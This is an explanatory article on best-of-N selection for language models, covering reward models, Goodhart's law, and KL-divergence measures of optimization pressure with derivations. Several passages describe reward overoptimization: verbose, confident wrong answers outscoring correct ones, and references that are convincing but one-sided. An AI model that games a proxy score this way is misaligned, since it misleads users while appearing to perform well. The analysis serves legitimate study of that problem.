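# Best-of-N selection as a measure of optimization pressure on language model outputs

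## What is best-of-N selection, and why is it called optimization?

Best-of-N selection is a way of getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. A program draws N independent answers to the same prompt, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. Many papers call the method best-of-N sampling, reranking or rejection sampling. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

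Best-of-N is useful both in products and in research. Because the rule is simple, researchers can compute how strongly a given N pushes answers towards high scores, then check how this affects the answers' real quality. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of imperfect scores, describes the method as well suited to such studies because it performs reliably and is easy to analyze.

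### One prompt, four answers

A language model assigns probabilities to text. As Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on training such models, it works on tokens, which are chunks of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. Repeating this step produces a whole answer. A program usually picks each token at random according to the predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different answer on every run. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. The base model is the model that supplies the candidates, viewed as this distribution.

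In the example below, a model generates four answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" The answers are made up, but the scores come from a worked example in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that also has four answers to one prompt.

| Draw | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Air scatters blue light more strongly than red light. | 0.7 |
| 2 | The sky reflects the blue of the oceans. | 0.3 |
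| 3 | It has to do with sunlight and the air. | 0.5 |
| 4 | The sky is not always blue. | 0.2 |

Best-of-4 returns the highest-scoring of four answers and discards the other three. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the algorithm in three lines: draw the candidates, look up their scores, and return the candidate with the highest score.

Only the ranking of the scores affects the result, so multiplying all four by 100 would leave the same answer on top. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists this among the method's advantages. The result depends heavily on N. With N = 1, the procedure reproduces the base model. As N grows, the returned answer comes more often from the small set of answers that score very high and that the base model rarely produces, but it is always an answer the base model can produce.

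### Where the scores come from

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) lists several kinds of scorer in use: unit tests (small programs that check whether code works), majority votes among the candidates, a second language model acting as judge, and reward models. Reward models are trained to score outputs, usually on people's choices between pairs of them.

Stiennon and colleagues, working at OpenAI, trained theirs to judge summaries of Reddit posts. Hired labelers read a post with two summaries and picked the better one, and the team released 64,832 such comparisons. The reward model began as a language model that could already summarize. The researchers added a final layer that outputs a single number, r, and trained the result to minimize

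$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\,(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}}),$$

averaged over the comparisons. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the predicted probability that a labeler will choose the summary with the first score. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts a 73% chance. If the labeler does choose the summary with the one-point lead, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler chooses the other one, the loss is 1.31, and training shifts the two scores to reduce it. Only the gap between scores enters the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

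The user wants, for example, a faithful summary or a correct explanation. Huang and colleagues call this quality the true reward and assume that the system's designer cannot observe it. The score used for selection is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward.

The summarization work shows how imperfect a reward model can be. Its reward model had limited capacity and was trained on a modest number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries. Even so, when the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger of their two reward models scored the original above the altered version about 97% of the time. But it was biased toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only about 65% of the time, compared with 76% for human evaluators. When the choice was between a post's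 title and the same title written twice, the model scored the repeated version higher in roughly four cases out of ten.

Human choices are a proxy too. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so the training data was quite noisy. Labelers' errors can also be systematic. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions with references from the web, and warned that their procedure rewarded references that labelers would find convincing, even if those references gave a one-sided picture of the evidence. A reward model that predicted labelers' choices perfectly would reward the same references.

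### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

The general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's original formulation was narrower. He wrote that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*).

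A fifth draw for the sky question shows how this can happen under selection. Suppose it is a long, confident and entirely wrong account of light bouncing off the oceans, and a reward model that overrates length gives it 0.8. Best-of-4 returned a correct answer, but best-of-5 returns this one, which has a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. *Lecture 9*, from the same course as Lambert's overview, lists verbose, confident answers that are no more helpful among the typical signs of a gamed reward model.

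One unlucky draw proves little, since another fifth draw might have been better than the first four, so what matters is the average result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "overoptimization" for the case in which optimizing too much against a learned proxy reward eventually harms the true objective. The term therefore covers the range in which more optimization of the proxy reward lowers the true reward, but not the range in which the true reward still rises, only more slowly than the proxy. Experiments with best-of-N have found both, with quality first rising and later falling as N increases.

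### From reranking summaries to present use

Stiennon and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning in their 2020 summarization project, but they also used best-of-N selection to test the scores, reasoning that a good score should still lead to good summaries when someone optimizes against it. They drew samples from a model with 1.3 billion parameters and selected among as many as 2,048 of them. Some runs used reward models as the scorer, and others used ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Human judges rated the summaries chosen by ROUGE well below those chosen by the reward models. The paper calls best-of-N an inefficient optimization technique, which is fair, since at N = 2,048 it discards 2,047 summaries for each one it keeps.

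A year later, selection worked better than reinforcement learning in WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that could search the web before answering. Nakano and colleagues drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and let a reward model pick the one it scored highest. Labelers preferred the largest model with best-of-64 to the same model without selection in 68% of comparisons. With reinforcement learning against the same kind of score instead, the figure was 58%. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including one specific to browsing: with 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and judge what it found in hindsight. Labelers preferred the answers of the best WebGPT model, which used selection and no reinforcement learning, to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time.

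The method is still widely used. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* describes drawing many candidates and keeping one as a standard way to raise the accuracy of language models and agents. According to Lambert, companies often apply related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of their chat products, which use extra computation on each query. Laboratories also use selection to test the limits of a model's performance. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with a learned scoring model and computation equivalent to 256 samples. The version available to customers at the time did not include this feature.

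Best-of-N selection needs only samples from the base model, which is part of its appeal. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to use feedback from drivers to improve a third-party voice assistant. The manufacturer can send prompts and read answers, but it cannot change the weights.

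Even with better models, however, selection is not always the best choice. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested it on questions about videos, using a strong model to score another model's candidates. On one benchmark, a scorer called Muse did better when it answered the questions itself than when it chose among the candidates. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the same benchmark when it chose among the candidates than when it answered alone.

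The other main use is in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a finished product. A team selects good answers and then trains a model on them. Lambert reserves the name rejection sampling for this version, in which the weights change after the selection. *RubricHub* (2026) follows this pattern closely, although its candidates come from several models and not from a single base distribution. A scorer checks each candidate against a list of weighted criteria, and the best one becomes training data if it clears a minimum score. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on coding agents, describes a looser filter for cases with plenty of candidates, which keeps every sample above a cutoff.

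### Why selection counts as optimization

It makes sense to call best-of-N selection "optimization" when the term refers to the whole procedure, including the scorer and the rule that keeps the highest-scoring output. This is true even though no weights change during the procedure, each output is sampled independently of the others, and the base model need not pursue any goal.

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* divides optimization into two clusters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world and has to steer as it goes. A selection process can try many candidates and get feedback on each, and only its final output matters. The most basic selection process is a filter, which accepts some elements and rejects others. Demski considers a filter a limited optimizer because it makes a single pass, whereas natural selection filters repeatedly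 over generations. Best-of-N is a single-pass filter that searches by sampling and ranking outputs, with the score as its objective.

Demski also discusses a stricter definition, under which an optimizer must search internally for possibilities that rate highly on an explicit objective. The base model, scorer and ranking rule together arguably meet even this definition, though the base model alone may not. The pressure towards high scores therefore does not require the base model to have a goal, and an operator can increase that pressure by raising N.

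Best-of-N also has an unusually clear baseline for measuring optimization pressure. Demski points out that a selection process's output can be compared with a randomly chosen element, which in best-of-N is a single ordinary sample from the base model.

### KL divergence, nats and bits

The usual way to make this comparison is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It starts from the density ratio, which is how many times likelier an output is after selection than under the base model. The KL divergence is the logarithm of that ratio, averaged over the outputs of the new distribution:

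$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{base}) = \sum_y p_{\text{new}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}.$$

Suppose a base model gives a good answer 10% of the time and a bad one otherwise, and the scorer can tell good from bad but makes no finer distinctions. Best-of-4 returns a bad answer only if all four draws are bad, which has probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The probability of a good answer therefore rises from 0.1 to about 0.344.

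| Outcome | Base model | After best-of-4 | Density ratio | Natural log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.100 | 0.344 | 3.44 | 1.235 |
| Bad | 0.900 | 0.656 | 0.73 | −0.316 |

Weighting the logarithms by the new probabilities gives a divergence of 0.344 × 1.235 − 0.656 × 0.316, or about 0.22 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the same divergence is about 0.31 bits, since one nat is about 1.44 bits. If selection changed nothing, every ratio would be 1 and the divergence would be zero.

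If a program keeps drawing until it gets an answer in a target set of good answers, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that a single draw lands in that set, according to OpenAI's post. For a 10% target, that is 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a target that one draw in two would hit corresponds to one bit, one in four to two bits, and one in a million to about 20. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed quantifying optimization similarly, by how small a target a process hits within a larger space of outcomes.

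OpenAI's post uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization someone has done, and Gao and colleagues plot their results against it. Optimization pressure, in this sense, is the distance in nats or bits between the selected outputs and the base model's. KL divergence doesn't measure quality. Making every answer ruder would increase it, just as making every answer more accurate would, so experimenters have to measure true reward separately. The scorer in the example gave only two grades. If a scorer instead ranks all possible answers without ties, and no single answer is common, the divergence depends only on N and grows roughly as the logarithm of N.

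## How many bits of optimization does choosing the best of N apply?

If scores never tie and no single answer is common, choosing the best of N answers applies log N − (N−1)/N nats of optimization. Best-of-64 applies 3.17 nats, or 4.58 bits. The formula depends only on N because N determines how high the best draw tends to rank among the answers the model could give.

### Deriving the formula

The derivation replaces each answer's score with its score quantile, u, the probability that a fresh draw from the base model scores no higher. An answer with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of draws. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the scorer, because each tenth of the ranking contains a tenth of all draws by definition.

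The best of N draws has a quantile below u only if all N draws do. The draws are independent, so the probability of this is u multiplied by itself N times, or u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the returned answer's quantile, and since a single draw has density 1 everywhere, this is also the density ratio:

$$\text{density ratio at quantile } u = N u^{N-1}.$$

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) derive the same density in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* for a simple case in which the outputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and higher numbers earn more reward.

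Choosing the best of 4 makes an answer at the 99th percentile 3.88 times as likely, an answer at the median half as likely, and an answer at the 10th percentile 0.004 times as likely. The break-even point is the 63rd percentile, so the top 37% of answers become more likely and the rest less likely.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the returned answers. Because every answer has its own quantile when scores never tie, averaging over quantiles gives the same result as averaging over answers:

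$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \log N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log u \, du.$$

Integration by parts shows that the last integral, which is the average of log u over the returned answers, equals −1/N. So

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

| N | Nats | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 |
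| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 11.56 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.43 |

For large N, best-of-N applies almost one nat less optimization than log N, which OpenAI describes as the naive guess. The guess comes from the fact that best-of-N roughly takes the top 1/N of the distribution. Sampling until a draw lands in the top 1/N would apply exactly log N nats and take N draws on average. Best-of-N always stops after N draws, and for large N, about 37% of the time none of them is in the top 1/N.

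### What one more bit costs

Doubling N adds log 2 − 1/(2N) nats, which is one bit minus about 0.72/N bits. Going from one answer to two adds only 0.28 bits, from 2 to 4 adds 0.64, and from 64 to 128 adds 0.99. After that, each further bit requires almost exactly twice as many samples.

Reaching a divergence of D nats takes about e^(D+1) samples when D is more than a few nats. Ten nats takes about 60,000 samples, 20 bits about 2.9 million, and 30 bits about 2.9 billion. OpenAI considers the method's main limitation to be that divergence grows only logarithmically with N, and judges best-of-N suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

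Importance sampling, a method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another, has a similar exponential sample requirement. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in a fairly general setting it needs about e^D samples, where D is the KL divergence, in nats, of the target distribution from the sampled one. Each additional bit of divergence therefore doubles the number of samples needed, as in best-of-N selection.

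Selecting more often can apply more optimization with the same amount of sampling. A program can generate N candidates for the next block of text, keep the best one, and continue from there. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the divergence of this blockwise method is at most the average number of blocks times (log N − (N−1)/N). For an answer of ten blocks with four candidates each, that bound is 6.4 nats, though the actual divergence may be lower. This takes about as much sampling as four complete answers, whereas selecting among complete answers would take about 1,600 of them to reach 6.4 nats. However, the blockwise method needs a scorer that can judge unfinished text.

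### How much likelier a single answer can become

The density ratio is largest at u = 1, where it equals N. This limit also follows without calculus, because best-of-N can only return an answer it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given answer at least once in N draws is at most N times the chance of drawing it in one. The argument holds for any scorer, with or without ties. Even a scorer built to find the worst possible answer could not make that answer more than N times as likely, so the ratio is useful for reasoning about rare harms.

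Most returned answers fall short of the maximum, but not by much. The mean squared ratio, averaged over the base model's outputs, is

$$\int_0^1 \left(N u^{N-1}\right)^2 du = \frac{N^2}{2N-1}.$$

The mean squared ratio is also the average density ratio over the returned answers, because selection already multiplies each answer's original probability by its ratio. It equals 1.33 at N = 2, 2.29 at N = 4 and about N/2 when N is large. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the equivalent result for the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. This divergence is (N−1)²/(2N−1), exactly 1 less than the mean squared ratio.

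At N = 1,000, the plain average of the ratio is about 500, but the KL divergence corresponds to a ratio of only 368, because averaging logarithms gives less weight to the largest ratios. To study the answers that selection boosts most, it therefore helps to look at the ratio itself as well as the divergence.

The KL divergence also depends on the direction of the comparison. Averaging over the base model's outputs instead of the selected ones gives N − 1 − log N, according to Mroueh, or about 992 nats at N = 1,000. This value is so large because selection thoroughly removes the lower part of the ranking. It is a poor measure of how far selection moves outputs up the ranking, so KL divergence in the usual direction is the better measure of optimization pressure.

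### Yudkowsky's measure

The target-size measure in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* is the negative logarithm of the share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later post, uses a version that weights outcomes by their probability without optimization (the default). For best-of-N, the default is a single draw from the base model. The share of draws at least as good as an answer at quantile u is 1 − u, so the measure is −log(1 − u).

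For one ordinary draw, this quantity follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 nat, like the waiting time for a clock that is equally likely to ring at every moment. Taking the best of N draws then amounts to waiting for the last of N such clocks to ring. The average wait for the first ring is 1/N, since N clocks are running. After that, N − 1 clocks remain, and the next ring takes 1/(N−1) on average, until a single clock remains and takes an average of 1. The expected value for best-of-N is therefore the harmonic number

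$$H_N = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1N,$$

which is close to log N + 0.58 for large N. Mroueh uses the same exponential variables in an alternative proof of the KL formula.

At N = 1,000, Yudkowsky's measure averages 7.49 nats and the KL divergence is 5.91 nats. The gap approaches about 1.58 nats (2.28 bits) as N grows.

One nat of this gap is present before any selection. A single draw has a KL divergence of zero but averages 1 nat on Yudkowsky's measure, because every draw does at least as well as some of the alternatives, and some draws do very well by luck.

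The other 0.58 nats arises because Yudkowsky's measure concerns the whole tail of the ranking above a result, whereas KL divergence concerns the result itself. Best-of-N raises the probability of reaching quantile u or better from 1 − u to 1 − u^N. That is an increase by a factor of

$$\frac{1-u^N}{1-u} = 1 + u + u^2 + \dots + u^{N-1}.$$

The last of these N terms is the smallest, so the sum is at least N·u^(N−1), the density ratio. Selection therefore raises the chance of doing at least this well by more than it raises the chance of this particular result. The logarithm of the sum averages H_N − 1 over the returned answers, which leaves exactly the remaining gap.

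A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected to measuring optimization by tail probabilities, comparing it to the misuse of p-values in statistics. Suppose that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A result worth 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. Similarly, an answer at the median counts for one bit on Yudkowsky's measure, but best-of-16 returns answers near the median about 2,000 times less often than a single draw does. Such an answer was therefore probably not selected this way.

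Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky's measure doesn't account for the number of trials. This matters less for best-of-N, because N determines the measure's expected value, but individual results can still mislead. A one-in-a-million answer scores 13.8 nats even if it was the only draw, whereas the log density ratio cannot exceed log N. Yudkowsky's measure is good for describing how impressive a result is relative to the base model, but KL divergence better describes how much pressure the selection procedure applied.

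### Why the formula is only an upper bound

OpenAI states the KL formula for distributions without point masses, where no single answer has a probability above zero. Real language models never quite meet this condition, since they build answers from a finite set of tokens. But researchers have often treated the formula as exact. Gao and colleagues, for instance, used it to compute their best-of-N divergences, up to N = 60,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that for a discrete model the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence, for every N and every prompt.

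An answer with base probability p occupies an interval of length p on the quantile scale, running from a to b. Best-of-N returns this answer when the highest of N random points between 0 and 1 lands in the interval, which has probability b^N − a^N. Because the interval holds only one answer, selection within it achieves nothing, but the smooth formula treats it as many different answers, with those near b gaining more than those near a. Merging these into one answer can lower the KL divergence but never raise it, by the data processing inequality.

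Beirami and colleagues illustrate the error with a model that has just two possible outputs, each with probability one half, one of which scores higher. Best-of-N returns the lower-scoring output only if all N draws produce it, which happens with probability 2^(−N). The true divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log 2 - h\left(2^{-N}\right), \qquad h(x) = -x\log x - (1-x)\log(1-x).$$

The function h is never negative, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2 (0.69 nats, or one bit). The better output starts at probability one half and cannot become more than twice as likely. The table compares the true divergence with the formula's value and with an estimator that Beirami and colleagues propose to replace the formula.

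| N | True divergence (nats) | log N − (N−1)/N | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

Selection has nearly reached its limit by N = 16. Increasing N to 1,000 adds almost nothing, but it raises the formula's value by another 4.07 nats.

More generally, as N grows, best-of-N converges on the highest-scoring answer the model can produce, and the divergence approaches the negative logarithm of that answer's base probability. The divergence can rise unevenly. In another example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. At N = 100, the true divergence is 1.41 nats, against 3.62 from the formula, because selection usually returns the second-best output and the best one rarely appears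 among the samples. The divergence climbs again once N approaches 10,000 and the best output starts to appear, and it eventually approaches 9.2 nats.

Because the formula overestimates the KL divergence, it places each point too far to the right on a graph of reward against KL divergence, which makes best-of-N look less efficient than it is. Beirami and colleagues therefore describe published curves based on the formula as conservative.

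### When the formula is accurate

The formula is a good approximation when the base model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in N draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula exceeds the true value by at most

$$2N(N-1)\sum_y p(y)^2,$$

where p(y) is the base probability of answer y. The sum is the chance that two draws are identical, and N draws contain N(N−1)/2 pairs. The bound is therefore four times the expected number of identical pairs. This gives operators a practical check even if they can see only the text of the answers. If batches of N answers contain one identical pair per hundred batches on average, the formula is off by at most 0.04 nats.

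If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N−1)δ, so the formula is safe when N²δ is far below 1. This condition is stricter than necessary. With 100 equally likely outputs and N = 10, the bound is 1.8 nats, but the actual error is under 0.001 nats. In the paper's experiments with equally likely outputs, the formula worked well as long as N was far below the number of outputs, and the true divergence leveled off when N was around that number.

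Long, open-ended answers easily satisfy the condition, since even the most likely version of a 200-word essay usually has a tiny probability, but short factual answers may not. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 9B on four prompts from the Alpaca instruction set. For "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above their better estimates at N of about 20. They had picked the prompts by hand, and one of their two scores was the probability that the model itself gave to an answer. That score favors the most common answer, where the formula fails at the smallest N. The other score rewarded brevity and produced similar results. These tests show that the error can occur with a real model, but not how often it occurs with ordinary prompts and reward models.

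### Estimating the true divergence

Computing the divergence exactly requires the probability and score of every possible answer. The estimator from Beirami and colleagues needs only ε, the base model's probability for the answer that best-of-N returned. Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can compute ε.

The estimator treats the returned answer as the best one possible, so that it fills the top of the quantile scale from 1 − ε to 1. Best-of-N misses this slice with probability q = (1−ε)^N. The smooth formula covers everything below it:

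$$\hat{D} = (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon} + q\left[\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}\,(1-\log q)\right].$$

If Nε is far below 1, the answer would rarely appear in N draws, and the estimate is close to log N − (N−1)/N. If Nε is far above 1, the answer would almost always appear, and the estimate is close to log(1/ε), regardless of N. Averaging the estimate over repeated runs gives a value for one prompt, and averaging those values over prompts gives one for the dataset.

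The estimate never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues also prove that it is an upper bound on the true divergence when ε is the probability of the best answer the model can produce. An experimenter usually knows only the probability of the answer that best-of-N returned. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average estimate is still an upper bound when ε is that probability. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests. The estimate can also vary widely between runs when a rare, high-scoring answer appears in only some of them.

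### Ties between different answers

The estimator corrects for common answers, but it assumes that no two different answers have the same score. Many scorers violate this assumption. A set of unit tests may give every working program the same top mark, and a grader that checks only the final number gives full marks to every solution that reaches the correct one.

In the earlier example, the base model gives a good answer 10% of the time and the scorer only separates good from bad. Selection can make good answers at most ten times as likely, however large N is, so the divergence cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30 nats. At N = 64 the divergence is 2.29 nats, but the formula gives 3.17. The estimator also gives a value close to 3.17 if the good answers come in millions of different wordings, because each wording has a tiny ε. It gives 2.29 nats if ε is instead the total probability of all answers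 with the same score, which is 0.1 for the good answers.

Mroueh extends the proof of the upper bound to scorers that can give different outputs the same score, provided the returned answer is distributed like a random base-model answer with that score. Breaking ties at random satisfies this condition. The formula is exact only if every output has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

### Repeated and near-identical answers

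Repeated answers add no options, so a batch of 64 samples with five distinct answers offers only five choices. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses an effective number of answers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. Ten equally likely answers have an effective number of 10. If one answer has a probability of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each, the effective number is 1.2. The paper advises against sampling past this number for selection because it gives no benefit. It recommends making the answers more varied instead, for example by raising the sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common.

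That advice is too sweeping for best-of-N with a good scorer. In the example with five outputs, the effective number of answers is about 4, but the best output rarely appears before N reaches the thousands. An operator whose scorer can recognize that output has good reason to keep drawing. The advice makes more sense for majority voting, where rare answers lose anyway, and when the best answer is also a common one. Raising the temperature also changes the base distribution, so divergences measured at different temperatures have different zero points.

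Near-identical answers cause the opposite problem, because the KL divergence counts even a preference between two answers that differ by a comma as optimization. Suppose a model always names Paris as the capital of France but has 1,000 equally likely ways of wording the answer, and a reward model scores each wording slightly differently. Best-of-100 then applies about 3.6 nats of optimization, which changes only the wording.

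Suppose that half the answers name the right city and half the wrong one, again in thousands of wordings, and that every right answer outscores every wrong one. The divergence over complete texts follows the formula and keeps rising with N, while the divergence over the cities named levels off at one bit, as in the example with two outputs. By N = 16, practically every returned answer is right, and further selection can only favor features such as length, tone or phrasing.

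## How much quality can selection buy when the score is accurate?

How much a bit of optimization improves an answer depends on the score. In the best case, the score ranks answers exactly by their true reward. Best-of-N then beats a fresh answer from the base model with probability N/(N+1), but its average reward rises slowly as N grows. If the rewards of a model's answers follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 answers is on average only about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

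### The chance of beating a fresh answer

Suppose a model generates N + 1 answers to one prompt. One of them, picked at random, is the fresh answer, and best-of-N chooses among the other N. The fresh answer beats the selected one only if it is the best of all N + 1. Without ties, each answer is equally likely to be the best, so this happens with probability 1/(N+1), and best-of-N wins with probability N/(N+1). That is 80% for N = 4, 94.1% for N = 16 and 98.5% for N = 64. These probabilities don't depend on the distribution of rewards, because only the ranking matters.

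Beirami and colleagues use this argument as intuition and prove that N/(N+1) is an upper bound on the win rate when scores can tie and a tie counts as half a win. In their model with two equally likely outputs, the win rate levels off at 75%, because half of all fresh answers are already the better output and can only be tied. They also prove that if different answers never tie, the win rate falls short of N/(N+1) by at most (N−1)/2 times the chance that two draws are identical. This error bound grows with N, while their bound for the KL formula grows with N², so the win-rate formula stays accurate at larger N.

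Real win rates can be much lower than the theoretical ones. Labelers preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to unselected ones in 68% of comparisons, while the theoretical rate is 98.5%. Errors in the reward model probably explain part of the gap. But labelers also disagree with one another, so they would not have preferred the selected answers 98.5% of the time even if the answers had been ranked perfectly by average opinion.

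### A ceiling on the average gain

A win rate does not measure how much better the selected answer is. If rewards under the base model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a distribution within K nats of that model can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). This limit applies to any method of choosing or generating answers, including best-of-N.

The proof uses the exponentially tilted distribution, which multiplies each answer's base probability p(y) by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward r(y):

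$$p_t(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}.$$

The number t sets the strength of the tilt, and dividing by Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. For any other distribution q over answers, writing out the definition of KL divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_t) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) - t\,\mathbb{E}_q[r] + \log Z_t,$$

where E_q[r] is the average reward under q. A KL divergence is never negative, so

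$$t\,\mathbb{E}_q[r] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) + \log Z_t.$$

This is the entropy inequality. For normally distributed rewards with mean μ, log Z_t equals tμ + t²σ²/2. Substituting this, writing K for the divergence of q from the base model and dividing by t gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \mu \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The inequality holds for every positive t, and the limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal and sum to σ√(2K).

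The bound comes from research on misleading statistics. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who tests 2,000 genes for a correlation with weight change and reports the strongest one. Part of that correlation's lead over the others is luck, which tends to disappear in a new dataset. They prove that the average error from such choices is at most σ√(2I), where I is how strongly the choice depends on the noise in the data, measured in nats. For the best of N independent normal draws, I = log N, so the ceiling is σ√(2 log N). When the score is accurate, the same bound applies to the real gain in quality.

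Mroueh applied this kind of bound to language models, replacing log N with the smaller log N − (N−1)/N. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof from the entropy inequality and derives a separate limit that depends on how much preference data a learned score was trained on.

The table compares the average gain from best-of-N with the ceiling, both in units of σ.

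| N | Chance of beating a fresh answer | Average gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Here σ is the spread among answers to a single prompt. Scores across a dataset may vary widely because some prompts are harder than others, but selection among answers to one prompt cannot use that variation. If a model's answers to a prompt are all about equally good, selection improves quality very little, however large N is.

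The bound also limits losses, because the same proof works with the sign of the reward reversed. If true reward is normally distributed, selecting by even the worst possible score cannot lower the average true reward by more than σ√(2K).

### Why returns diminish

After N draws, the next one is a new best with probability 1/(N+1). The second draw has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first, while the 1,000th has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating the previous 999. Late improvements are also usually small, because a normal distribution thins out quickly at the top.

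Gains also diminish when measured in nats, because the ceiling implies that a gain of g standard deviations requires at least g²/2 nats. This minimum is 0.5 nats for the first standard deviation, and it rises by 1.5 for the second, 2.5 for the third and 3.5 for the fourth. Each further nat also takes more samples than the last. Best-of-60,000 gains about 4.27σ on average, so going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 adds about as much as going from one draw to four.

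The gain from selection is different for other reward distributions. The proof needs only an upper bound on log Z_t, so Mroueh states the ceiling for all "sub-Gaussian" rewards, meaning that log Z_t is no larger than for a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of σ. Any bounded reward is sub-Gaussian for some σ. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model is right 10% of the time, selection can raise the average reward by at most 0.9.

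Rewards with a longer upper tail allow larger gains. For an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average gain is the harmonic number H_N minus 1, or 6.49 at N = 1,000, nearly twice the ceiling for normal rewards. Each doubling of N then adds about 0.69, regardless of N. Mroueh concludes that a better algorithm cannot exceed the ceiling, but a base model whose rewards have a longer upper tail can raise it.

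### How close best-of-N comes to the best trade

Researchers often judge a method by how much reward or win rate it achieves at a given KL divergence from the base model, because a model that stays close to the base model probably keeps its other abilities. For a given limit on the divergence, the exponentially tilted distribution gives the highest possible average reward. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that it is the only distribution that does.

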